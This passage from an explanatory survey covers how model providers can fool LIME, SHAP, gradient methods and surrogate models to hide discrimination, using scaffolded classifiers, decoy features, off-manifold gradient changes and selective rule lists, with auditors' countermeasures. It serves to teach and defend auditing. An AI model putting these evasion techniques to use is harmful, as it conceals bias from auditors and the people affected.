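Slack and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets: COMPAS (6,172 defendants), Communities and Crime (1,994 American communities), and the German credit data. Their biased rules decided by race alone in the first two datasets and by sex alone in the third. The harmless rule used a decoy feature. In the first two datasets, this was an invented field with no connection to race, and in the German credit data it was an existing field, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The researchers built separate scaffolded models against LIME and SHAP, and tested them on the 10% of records they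 had held back.

The table shows the results with one decoy. "Hidden" is the share of cases in which the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanation. "Agreement" is the share of real records on which the scaffolded model made the same decision as the original biased rule.

| Dataset | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Agreement, LIME version | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
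| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

In one defendant's LIME explanation, the score for race went from −0.42 to zero, while the decoy's score went from zero to 0.42. When the model used two decoys, they took the top two places in LIME's ranking for nearly everybody. The attack worked less well on SHAP, where race lost first place for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads it over several features, including race.

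The models built to mislead LIME discriminated exactly as before, but those built to mislead SHAP discriminated less, because they misclassified some real records as artificial and applied the harmless rule to them. A random decoy agrees with the biased rule about half the time by chance. Agreement of 91% with the biased rule therefore implies that about 18% of the real defendants got the harmless rule, and agreement of 75% implies that about half of the communities did.

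These models would still fail a test for unequal outcomes. If the harmless rule applied equally often to both groups of defendants, the demographic parity gap would be about 0.82, compared with 1 for the original rule. An auditor with a representative sample of real decisions could see this gap without any explanation method. The experiments show that LIME and SHAP can miss blatant discrimination. They don't show how well a provider could hide a smaller bias that acceptance rates alone could not establish.

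### Changing the settings and comparing the methods

Varying the settings of LIME or SHAP can help an auditor measure how much choice the provider had, but it may not expose a scaffolded model. Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS. They varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood from a fifth of the default to about a quarter above it, and changed how LIME measures distance. Neither change made the manipulation less effective. For SHAP, they had used the centres of 10 clusters of records as reference data, and switching to 5 or 15 clusters made no difference. Filling absent features with zeros hid race even better. Stable results across settings are therefore no evidence that a model isn't scaffolded, because all the settings may produce artificial records that the detector recognises.

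Comparing LIME's results with SHAP's was more useful. Models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, so an auditor who ran both would find sex or race high on SHAP's list and missing from LIME's. But models built to mislead SHAP also misled LIME to varying degrees, so the two lists may not conflict as clearly.

Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP often disagree on honest models too, so disagreement can only justify further tests. It is more suspicious if it concerns the sensitive feature, persists when both methods use large samples, and affects most applicants. An auditor who finds this pattern should next check whether the model treats the artificial records differently from the real ones.

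### Comparing behaviour on real and artificial records

A simple comparison of acceptance rates can mislead. Suppose a model accepts 70% of real men and 50% of real women, but 60% of both among LIME's copies. This could be scaffolding, but a model with no scaffolding that uses only income could produce the same rates, because men in the real files earn more and LIME's noise weakens the link between sex and income. The auditor needs a comparison that controls for the other values in each record.

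Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, designed one for an auditor who can query the model but sees only its final decisions. She first collects real records and the model's decisions on them. For each further record, real or artificial, she finds the most similar real records in her collection and calculates

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

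where $d_{\text{same}}$ is a typical distance to the neighbours that got the same decision as this record, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those that got the opposite one. A low score means that the decision is out of place. If the model accepts an artificial record whose refused neighbours are at a distance of 1 and whose accepted neighbours are at a distance of 4, the score is $1/(4+1)=0.2$. If it refuses the same record, the score is 0.8.

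A single odd score proves nothing, so Carmichael and Scheirer compare the distributions of scores for real and artificial records. Their statistic is essentially the average score of the real records minus that of the artificial ones. They calculated it for Slack and colleagues' three datasets, with and without scaffolding.

| Method and model | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
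| LIME, no scaffolding | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| LIME, one decoy | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME, two decoys | 0.30 | 0.12 | Not tested |
| SHAP, no scaffolding | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, one decoy | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, two decoys | 0.25 | 0.12 | Not tested |

Any alarm threshold between 0 and 0.12 would have caught every scaffolded model without a false alarm with SHAP, but with LIME the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. LIME's copies are further from real data, so even an unmanipulated model's decisions on them look odd. Carmichael and Scheirer identified these ranges after seeing the results, and had only three unmanipulated models per method, so an auditor cannot simply adopt the thresholds.

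She could instead train ordinary models on her own records from the same population and see how they score. For German credit, this would have given her a clear reference point, because the LIME statistic was 0.07 without scaffolding and 0.18 with it. For Communities and Crime, the difference between 0.09 and 0.12 is so small that she would need several reference models to know how much the score varies by chance.

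The test can work with little data. On COMPAS, the scores hardly worsened when Carmichael and Scheirer used only 10% of the training records. The results became consistent once the test used about 1,000 artificial copies, a small fraction of the millions that LIME and SHAP generate to explain a whole test set. But the real records must be representative, and they can be expensive or difficult to collect. Querying a commercial model can also be expensive, and Carmichael and Scheirer advise spreading the queries out so that the provider does not notice the audit.

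Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a provider who uses the harmless rule only occasionally. If scaffolding affects only a few applicants, their records may barely change the averages, so the auditor should also examine the lowest individual scores. A high statistic shows that LIME and SHAP, run in the usual way, are unreliable for this model, but it doesn't establish the provider's motive. As they note, a company might conceal how its model works to protect privacy or to stop competitors copying it. The provider should still have to explain why its model responds differently to artificial records.

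### Explaining the model again with realistic records

If the model fails that comparison, the auditor can repeat LIME or SHAP with artificial records that the detector is less likely to recognise, so that the harmless rule answers fewer of the queries. Slack and colleagues tested the effect of detector quality by giving scaffolded COMPAS models detectors with different F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. With poor detectors, both LIME and SHAP ranked race first. LIME kept ranking race first until the F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but a provider needed a very accurate detector to hide race completely.

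Carmichael and Scheirer make the artificial records more realistic by removing those whose score $s$ is unusually low compared with the scores of real records. They generate replacements until the sample is complete, then run LIME or SHAP on the filtered sample. They measured the rank correlation between each explanation and the features that the model used on real records. This correlation was low even for unmanipulated models, so only changes in it are informative.

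For the COMPAS models with two decoys, filtering raised LIME's correlation from 0.10 to 0.31, the same value as for the model without scaffolding. SHAP's correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.26. The correlation improved for all ten combinations of scaffolded model and explanation method, though often only slightly. Race also reappeared as an important feature in the COMPAS explanations.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja instead replace the method LIME and SHAP use to create records. They train a generator on real data to produce new records whose values fit together, so that, for example, most large houses are also expensive. Of the three generators they tested, one based on decision trees usually worked best. They also gave the provider the same generators. This makes their test more demanding than one in which the provider expects only the standard methods, and more relevant to an audit whose procedure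 the provider knows in advance.

Their biased rules again used only race or sex. The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first in the explanation, so higher percentages are better for the auditor. The scaffolded models had one decoy. "Realistic" refers to records from the tree-based generator, which was fitted to the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Records the provider prepared for | LIME, standard | LIME, realistic | SHAP, standard | SHAP, realistic |
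|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Standard | 0% | 100% | 43% | 93% |
| COMPAS | Realistic | 5% | 100% | 25% | 20% |
| German credit | Standard | 0% | 100% | 10% | 28% |
| German credit | Realistic | 73% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime | Standard | 0% | 0% | 18% | 24% |
| Communities and Crime | Realistic | 0% | 0% | 34% | 0% |

Realistic records almost completely defeated the manipulation of LIME on COMPAS and German credit, even when the provider had prepared for them. They worked much less well for SHAP. On COMPAS, they helped only if the provider had not prepared for them, and on German credit, SHAP never ranked sex first when the provider had prepared. The title's claim that better sampling can prevent deception is therefore true only for some combinations of method and data.

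Realistic sampling did not protect LIME at all on the Communities and Crime dataset. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that this is because the dataset's 100 features depend on one another too strictly. For example, several are population shares that must add up to 1. A generator is unlikely to reproduce this constraint exactly, so a detector can recognise the records that violate it. Before relying on a generator, the auditor can train her own classifier to distinguish its records from real ones. If her classifier can tell them apart, the provider's detector probably can too.

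The auditor's choice of generator can decide whether LIME exposes a model built to mislead it. On both COMPAS and German credit, a provider that had prepared for a generator based on a type of neural network hid the sensitive feature from LIME every time the auditor used that generator. When she used the tree-based one instead, LIME ranked the feature first every time. This is a reason to keep the generator secret until the provider has handed over its model. Secrecy did not reliably help with SHAP. On German credit, every model prepared for either of these two generators kept sex out of first place in at least 92% of cases, whichever records the auditor used.

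Realistic artificial records can limit the discrimination even when they don't expose it, because a provider who fears discovery can apply the biased rule only when its detector rates a record as very likely to be real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied this threshold in one set of runs on COMPAS. When the provider had prepared for the tree-based generator, the model applied the biased rule to 85% of real cases at the lowest threshold, 54% at the middle one and 14% at the highest. With the standard artificial records, which are easier to recognise, it still applied the rule to about 95% of real cases at the highest threshold.

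Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling. IME fills in absent features from training records, while their version of SHAP used the centres of clusters, which may not resemble any real person. Against models prepared for IME's standard records, IME ranked the sensitive feature first for 77% of defendants and 67% of loan applicants, compared with 43% and 10% for SHAP. On Communities and Crime, IME's figure was only 7.5% with one decoy but 57% with two. IME also calculates the scores differently from SHAP, so the experiment does not show how much the reference records contributed. Even so, an auditor who uses SHAP should draw reference data from actual applicants instead of a few cluster centres.

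### What realistic records change in an honest explanation

Realistic sampling makes scaffolding harder, but it changes what the scores mean. The tree-based generator preserves the dependencies between features, and one version creates records similar to the person being examined. Sampling this way moves marginal SHAP towards conditional SHAP, which can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses.

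If sex rises in the ranking when an auditor re-explains a model using realistic records, the standard artificial records may have hidden the role of sex, or the realistic ones may have led SHAP to credit sex with the effect of a correlated feature. To distinguish the two, she can run both versions of SHAP on an ordinary model that she has trained without sex as an input, while still including sex in the list of features. If sex rises just as much for that model, the change is not evidence of scaffolding.

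On three datasets, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that better sampling changed the SHAP and IME scores of ordinary models very little. LIME's scores changed considerably, which they attribute to its sensitivity to small changes in the records. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about treating a difference between two LIME explanations as evidence of manipulation.

Carmichael and Scheirer describe two other ways to get realistic records. One is a variant of SHAP that draws its reference data from similar people, and the other is a variant of LIME that follows handwritten rules about which values can occur together. Both weaken scaffolding, but the LIME variant needs an expert to write the rules and works only with features that take discrete values. Another proposal uses only real records close to the applicant's. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja object that most datasets are too sparse for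 that, since few applicants have a neighbour who differs from them in only one field.

All of these approaches require representative data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. They also point out that the provider has to hide the feature in almost every explanation, while an auditor needs only a few revealing ones to start an investigation. By that standard, the 20% of defendants for whom SHAP still ranked race first is a useful result, but the zeros for German credit are not.

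### Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores

Since LIME fails abruptly and SHAP gradually, a combination might withstand a better detector than either method can alone. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SHLIME* by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. After repeating Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment with nearly the same results, they tried the combined score on models with detectors of varying quality. The combined score's accuracy at identifying race as the important feature stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then fell gradually.

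That is an improvement on the two separate methods, but the result comes from one dataset and from scaffolded models designed to mislead LIME or SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues did not build a model to mislead SHLIME itself. They acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison, because the separate methods were tested on models built specifically to mislead them. They also left open how well the combined score explains ordinary models.

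Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores can mislead an auditor. If LIME gives race a score of zero and SHAP gives it 0.4, the product is zero, which hides the disagreement between the two methods. Two negative scores also produce a positive product, so a feature that counts against an applicant seems to count in her favour. SHAP values can be negative, as the value for sex was for the woman in the bank example, although Chauhan and colleagues treat them as lying between 0 and 1. The auditor can keep the two scores separate and compare the rank of the sensitive feature in each without losing any information.

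### Checking an explanation against real decisions

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* proposes AXE, a method that tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's decisions. It uses no artificial records. For each person, AXE finds the people in the dataset who are most similar on those features and predicts that the model made the same decision for that person as for most of them. The explanations' score is the share of correct predictions. AXE needs only records, decisions and explanations, so an auditor who trusts the sample of decisions can use it without querying the model.

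If a bank decides by sex alone, people of the same sex always get the same decision, so the explanation "sex" scores 1. A decoy that has no influence on real decisions predicts little about them. The harmless rule cannot affect these results, because AXE never sends the model a record that would trigger it.

The test used ten scaffolded models like those Slack and colleagues built, two for German credit and four for each of the other two datasets. Half were designed to mislead LIME and half to mislead SHAP, and each used one or two decoy features. The researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves, each with a single important feature. AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1 and those naming a decoy between 0.68 and 0.765. The correct explanation scored higher for all ten models, which the paper calls 100% detection.

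Two rival faithfulness scores did much worse. PGI, which disturbs the highest-ranked features, failed for three of the ten models, and PGU, which disturbs the lowest-ranked ones, failed for seven. These failures are expected, since disturbing a feature creates the kind of artificial record that activates the harmless rule. Comprehensiveness, the faithfulness score in the previous section's specification, has the same weakness if removing features produces unrealistic records.

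The result of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model relied on only one feature and every explanation named only one. Suppose that the invented bank, which requires 50 points and gives men 20 extra, has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and that a third of each sex earns €20,000, a third €40,000 and a third €60,000. The bank rejects everybody in the lowest income group, accepts everybody in the highest, and accepts only the men in the middle. Income alone predicts 83% of decisions, and sex alone predicts 67%. AXE would therefore score an explanation that mentions only income higher than one that mentions only sex, although sex decides the outcome for a third of the applicants. An explanation with both features would score 100%, so the auditor should also check how much adding sex to the provider's list improves the score.

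AXE also cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely predicts its decisions. In the invented town, group membership and postcode agree for 90% of people. If the model uses only postcode, the explanation "group membership" still scores 0.9. If the two always agree, both explanations score 1, whichever feature the model uses. According to the paper, AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, but this holds only when no permitted feature predicts the decisions equally well. A high score for sex is good evidence that decisions differ by sex, but weak evidence that the model uses sex directly.

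Carmichael and Scheirer, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, and the AXE paper tested their methods against scaffolded models on the same three datasets, while Chauhan and colleagues used only COMPAS. All four considered only variations of Slack and colleagues' design. In *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2027) report that a different kind of model evaded Carmichael and Scheirer's detector on four tabular datasets. An auditor can therefore treat a positive result from these tests as a reason to investigate, but a negative result rules out only the manipulations that the tests can detect.

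## When several methods agree and are all wrong

Several attribution methods can agree and all be wrong if they share a weakness and the provider has altered the model to exploit it. An auditor who gets different answers from different methods might run several more and trust whatever most of them have in common, since it seems unlikely that they are all mistaken. This could mislead the auditor if, for example, six methods all rank sex near the bottom even though the model relies heavily on it.

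### Six methods and one hidden feature

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) altered neural networks so that the output barely responded to small changes in a chosen sensitive feature. They tested ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, using four datasets (Adult, German credit, COMPAS and bank marketing) and four features (age, sex, race and marital status). They ranked each network's input features with six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient), LIME, and an approximation of SHAP that averages gradients.

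The table shows the number of people in the Adult training data for whom sex was among the five most important features. The figures are averages over ten networks with five hidden layers each.

| Method | Before the alteration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1,984.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4,485.0 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4,510.5 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,904.2 | 0 |
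| LIME | 4,029.1 | 28.6 |
| SHAP | 3,821.1 | 0.1 |

The feature also dropped in the rankings for people outside the training data. Accuracy for these people fell by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature. The models changed more than these figures suggest, because 7% to 19% of their decisions were different. For sex in the Adult data, accuracy fell by 2.7 points but 10.3% of decisions changed, with about 6.5% of people going from a correct prediction to a wrong one and 3.8% going the other way. An auditor would need the original model to notice these changes.

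Dimanov and colleagues calculated six fairness measures, including the demographic parity gap, and found that the alteration made some models fairer and others less fair. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they reported that networks with up to five hidden layers consistently became less fair, while deeper ones gave mixed results. They found this surprising and did not explain it. A low attribution for sex was therefore almost no evidence of how equally the model treated men and women.

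Dimanov and colleagues give two reasons to think that the altered networks still used the sensitive feature, and that its low scores were therefore misleading. Networks trained with the feature held constant were clearly less accurate than the altered ones, which suggests that the altered ones still drew information from it. Partial dependence plots also showed the average output changing with the feature. An auditor needs the training data to repeat the first check, and it fails when a proxy carries the same information, because holding the feature constant then does not reduce accuracy. The second requires only queries and real records, but opposite effects on different people can cancel in the average. Neither check shows how much of the original dependence survived. The paper does not report how many decisions reverse when only the sensitive feature changes, which would have measured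 this.

### How slopes can change while decisions stay the same

Many of a model's gradients, or slopes, can change without affecting its decisions on real people. The simplest case is a feature with only two values. The invented bank codes women as $s=0$ and men as $s=1$, and adds $20s$ points. Suppose it adds $20(3s^2-2s^3)$ points instead. Women still get 0 and men still get 20, so no applicant's score changes. But the new curve is flat at both ends and rises only between them, where there are no applicants. The plain gradient and gradient times input now give sex an attribution of zero for every applicant.

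Flat ends alone would not mislead all six methods. For this rule, integrated gradients with a male baseline would still give a woman −20, because its scores have to add up, and exact SHAP with all applicants as reference data would still give her −10. So something else must have happened in Dimanov and colleagues' networks. Interactions between features may have shifted credit away from the sensitive feature along the paths over which these methods average, or the networks may actually rely on it less.

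Slopes are also undetermined when features depend on one another. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain this geometrically. Suppose every applicant to a bank opened a first account at 18, so the length of the credit history $h$ is always the age $a$ minus 18. On a graph of $h$ against $a$, all real applicants lie on one straight line. The data contain no 30-year-old with 25 years of credit history, so they don't determine how a model should score one. The three rules in the table give every real applicant the same score.

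| Score | Gradient for age | Gradient for credit history | Change when a real applicant is one year older |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100-a$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $82-h$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $64+a-2h$ | +1 | −2 | −1 |

Older applicants get lower scores under all three rules, but the attribution for age can be negative, zero or positive. Under the third rule, the bank appears to favour older people. The second rule doesn't use age as an input, so its attribution of zero is correct about direct use, but it would mislead an auditor investigating proxy use.

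Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that the real data have $D$ features but lie on a smooth surface with only $d$ dimensions, like the line in the example, which has one dimension among two features. For any model, there is another that gives the same output everywhere on the surface but whose gradient explanation $h$ is close to any target $h^t$ the provider likes:

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(h_i-h_i^t\bigr)^2\le\frac dD$$

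The scores are rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the left side can never exceed 1. The real data fix the slopes in the $d$ directions along the surface, and the provider can choose the others. For pictures of clothing with 784 pixels, which Anders and colleagues treated as having 30 dimensions around each picture, the bound is about 0.04. If 15 of the 20 fields in a loan file vary freely, the bound is 0.75, which is a very weak guarantee for the provider. The theorem is therefore more worrying for images than for short loan files, although a single redundant field can be enough to hide the one that matters, as credit history hid age.

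### Experiments with loans and images

Anders and colleagues first illustrated the problem with artificial loan data. Their model gave gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. They then added taxes, fixed at 40% of income, to the data. A model with weights of 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes would give the same outputs on this data. Gender's share of the total weight, ignoring signs, fell from 90% to less than 0.1%, so the explanation seemed purely financial.

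But gender's weight did not change, so an auditor who had asked for attributions in points as well as ranks would see the same effect as before. She could also notice that income and taxes have very large scores with opposite signs. If she multiplied each weight by the applicant's value and added the two results, she would get 0.1 times income, which was income's original contribution. When fields are closely related, it is worth asking for their scores both separately and as a sum.

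In their image experiments, Anders and colleagues altered models so that the explanations took the shape of the number 42, whatever the picture showed. The images were handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. One altered model could mislead the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients together. The similarity between the explanations and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The paper reports a change in accuracy of about 0.2%, which is fair for the digits and clothing, but accuracy on the colour photographs fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

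### Keeping only the part that lies along the data

Anders and colleagues propose discarding the part of the explanation that the provider can choose freely. A projection $P$ removes every component that points away from the surface of the real data, leaving $\hat h(x)=P\,h(x)$. In the age example, the line rises by one year of credit history for each year of age, so the projection replaces the gradients for age and credit history with their average. All three rules then give −0.5 to each. In the loan example, the projected weights are about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, whichever version of the model the bank submits.

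The drawback of projection is that the auditor can no longer tell which of two related features the model uses, just as she can't with conditional SHAP. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, averaging attributions over many retrained models has a similar drawback, since it makes the ranking stable but leaves closely related features tied. Projection is therefore better suited to claims about proxy use than to claims about direct use.

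To use this method, an auditor needs the model's gradients and enough real records to estimate the surface the data lie on. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated the surface around each picture from its nearest neighbours. The colour photographs had no close neighbours, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They had no proof that autoencoders find the right surface outside an idealised case, and they expected the method to be computationally demanding and difficult on larger image collections.

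With the estimated surfaces, the explanations of the original and altered models looked alike again. Anders and colleagues also altered models specifically to mislead the projected explanations, which is a more demanding test than many defences face. The projected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate than the ordinary ones. But these tests all used images, and in the loan example Anders and colleagues knew the exact relationship between income and taxes.

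An error in the estimated shape of the data can make the manipulation work again. Suppose the bank uses the rule $-80+9a-10h$, which again gives every real applicant a score of $100-a$. The auditor estimates from a poor sample that credit history rises by only 0.8 years for each year of age. Along her line, the score appears to rise by $9-10\times0.8=1$ point a year, when it actually falls by 1. The projected attribution for age is then +0.61, and she concludes that the bank favours older applicants. The larger the opposing coefficients in the rule, the smaller the error needed to reverse the sign.

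This trick works less well on real data, because few relationships between features are exact. An applicant who opened her first account at 19 has one year less credit history than the line predicts, and this rule gives her 10 extra points for it. Differences of that size between otherwise similar applicants should make an auditor suspicious.

Recent work has improved parts of the method without testing it against a dishonest provider. *GeoEdit* (2026), a paper on image editing, uses a generative model to estimate the directions along the data and bounds the error. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) applies a projection to model outputs that lie on a circle, so it doesn't need to estimate their shape.

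### Uneven transfer between methods

A manipulation aimed at one gradient method may also mislead another, or may not affect it. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered three well-known image classifiers so that their explanations highlighted the wrong parts of a picture. Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. They also hid the role of race and sex in a model trained on the Adult data, with almost no loss of accuracy.

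They compared the plain gradient with two related methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network to the input, and Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions of the picture. The table shows how often explanations of one classifier, ResNet50, wrongly highlighted the border in a test on 10,000 pictures.

| Method the manipulation targeted | LRP misled | Gradient misled | Grad-CAM misled |
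|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 83% | 81% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 1% | 0% | 97% |

If LRP and Grad-CAM agree, an auditor can largely rule out this manipulation by a provider who prepared only for Grad-CAM, but she can be less confident of ruling it out if the provider prepared for LRP. Heo and colleagues could not fully explain this difference.

SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, which Heo and colleagues attribute to its averaging. The researchers could get a convincing false explanation from it only by accepting a loss of about 10% in top-five accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. A removal test exposed a false explanation: disturbing the pixels it ranked highest harmed the prediction less than disturbing random pixels. An auditor can repeat this test with queries alone, although a scaffolded model could evade it. Adding random noise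 to the model's parameters did not reveal the manipulation.

Heo and colleagues warn that a regulator could not detect the hidden bias without the original model or the training data, but this is true only if the regulator cannot query the model.

Later studies have extended these attacks. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes models trained to give such misleading maps and proposes a replacement for Grad-CAM that explains the whole decision instead of a single output score. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations for models based on CLIP, which matches pictures with text, can also be manipulated in targeted ways without changing the predictions.

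Some proposed defences depend on the provider's cooperation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) makes explanations more stable by combining a smoothing step with adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small malicious changes to its input. But the provider does the training, and Heo and colleagues manipulated even an adversarially trained model. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) argues that such training in effect penalises large gradients. An honest provider's model may therefore have unusually small gradients, so these are not proof of concealment.

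### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between methods is evidence only if the methods could have failed independently. The six methods that Dimanov and colleagues used had little independence, so their agreement was closer to one measurement repeated six times than to six separate ones. All six rely on the slope of the model's output. Three use the slope at the person's own record, two average slopes along a path, and LIME estimates a slope from altered copies of the record.

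LIME and SHAP share a different weakness, their reliance on artificial records. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tested both on scaffolded models in ten experiments. With one exception, neither method ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 5% of cases. The scaffolding did not distort the results of the paper's own method, which works differently. An auditor who trusted the agreement between LIME and SHAP would have cleared nearly all of these models.

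The plain gradient and a direct change to the sex field have different weaknesses. With the flat-ended rule, the gradient is zero, but changing the field moves the score by 20 points. A scaffolded model might respond harmlessly to the changed record, but that would not flatten the gradient at the real one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast, in which gradient methods fail because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes and perturbation methods fail because they use inputs unlike the real data. A provider who knows about both checks could still try to defeat them, but it would have to solve two problems at once.

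Clean results from several methods are much stronger evidence when the methods err independently. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that a model uses sex, and that each method misses such use 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One clean result lowers the probability that the model uses sex to 17%. Three clean results lower it to 0.8% if the methods err independently, but leave it at 17% if they always miss the same models. Now suppose the methods err independently on ordinary models, but one in ten models that use sex has been built to mislead all of them. Three clean results then leave a probability of about 10%, and adding more methods with the same weakness can't bring it below 9%.

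Disagreements between methods are harder to interpret when an auditor chooses the methods to be independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only when two methods treat absent features the same way and use the same baseline, path and artificial inputs. But methods this similar are also likely to fail together. An auditor can use similar methods to check for calculation errors, and methods that work differently to check for manipulation.

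Agreement can mislead even when nobody has altered the model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 Small represents the sentiment of film reviews. They trained small classifiers on its internal features, then scored those features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. For a linear classifier, the three methods reduce to the same formula, so they agreed perfectly. For a small neural network, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers also changed the features and measured the effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The correlation between that effect and the attributions was only 0.20 to 0.28. This may be partly because the attributions explained the classifier, while the intervention measured the effect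 on the language model.

They also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. The attributions scored 0.79 at identifying the affected features when the edit added an expression of sentiment, but only 0.52 when it deleted a sentiment word, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the same holds for loan models, an auditor has more reason to doubt several methods when they agree that sex made no difference than when they agree that it did.

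## Checking simplified models and data samples supplied by the company

A company that won't let an auditor run its model may instead offer her a readable surrogate for it or a sample of past decisions. The company can mislead her by choosing which surrogate or records she sees, even if the surrogate matches the model as closely as the company claims and every record is genuine.

### How a surrogate can look fairer than the black box

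Suppose a bank accepts 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so its demographic parity gap is 0.2. A surrogate refuses ten of the accepted men, accepts ten of the refused women, and otherwise agrees with the bank's model. It accepts 50 applicants from each group, so its gap is zero, yet its fidelity is 90%.

Closing the gap takes fewer changes if one group is small. If 160 men and 40 women apply and the bank accepts them at the same rates as before, the surrogate only has to accept eight more women, and its fidelity is 96%. In general, if the smaller group makes up a share $\pi$ of the applicants, the highest fidelity a surrogate can have while narrowing the gap from $\Delta_B$ to $\Delta_S$ is

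$$1-\pi(\Delta_B-\Delta_S)$$

A readable surrogate can use only a few rules, so it can't pick out individuals this precisely. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues tested how close actual rules could come. They trained random forests on the Adult census data and, to predict reoffending, on COMPAS records. From 600 candidate lists of if-then rules for each dataset, they chose the one with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the random forest's gap. They then ranked the features of the forest and the chosen list with FairML, a tool that estimates each feature's importance by querying a model.

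| Dataset | Black box's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity | Rank of sensitive feature in black box | Rank in surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% | 2nd | Last |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% | 5th | 13th |

The formula above implies that narrowing the gaps this much requires changing at most 3.6% of the answers on Adult and 4.5% on COMPAS. The surrogates disagreed with the black boxes far more often, for 9.2% of people on Adult and 25.2% on COMPAS. Most of that disagreement could have arisen because the rules are simple, so an auditor who sees a fidelity of 91% can't tell whether any of the errors are deliberate.

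Aïvodji and colleagues also looked for explanations of single decisions. They took 2,634 women whom the Adult model had classed as low earners. For each woman, they searched for a rule list that gave her the same answer but treated men and women similar to her more equally. With the strongest setting, they found a rule list for every woman that had no gap between the men and women similar to her. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a rule that classes everybody as a low earner also gives each woman the same answer and has no gap. But it does show that an explanation's agreement with one person's decision is no evidence that the explanation is honest.

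The same rule is a useful baseline for a whole population. If a bank refuses 90% of its applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 90%. An auditor should therefore check how much higher the fidelity of the company's surrogate is than that of a constant answer.

### New applicants and updated models

Since the company builds the surrogate on a particular group of people, an auditor might try to expose it by testing it on others. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this approach with four types of black box, three types of surrogate and four measures of unfairness. They built each surrogate on about a sixth of the data, which represented the people who had demanded an explanation, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits. The last column of the table gives the fidelity of logistic regression surrogates that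 were at most half as unfair as the black box, whichever measure of unfairness they used.

| Dataset | People | Sensitive feature | Black boxes' parity gaps | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Sex | 0.16–0.17 | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | 41,175 | Age | 0.09–0.10 | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Race | 0.24–0.28 | Above 81% |
| Default credit | 29,986 | Sex | 0.02–0.03 | Above 90% |

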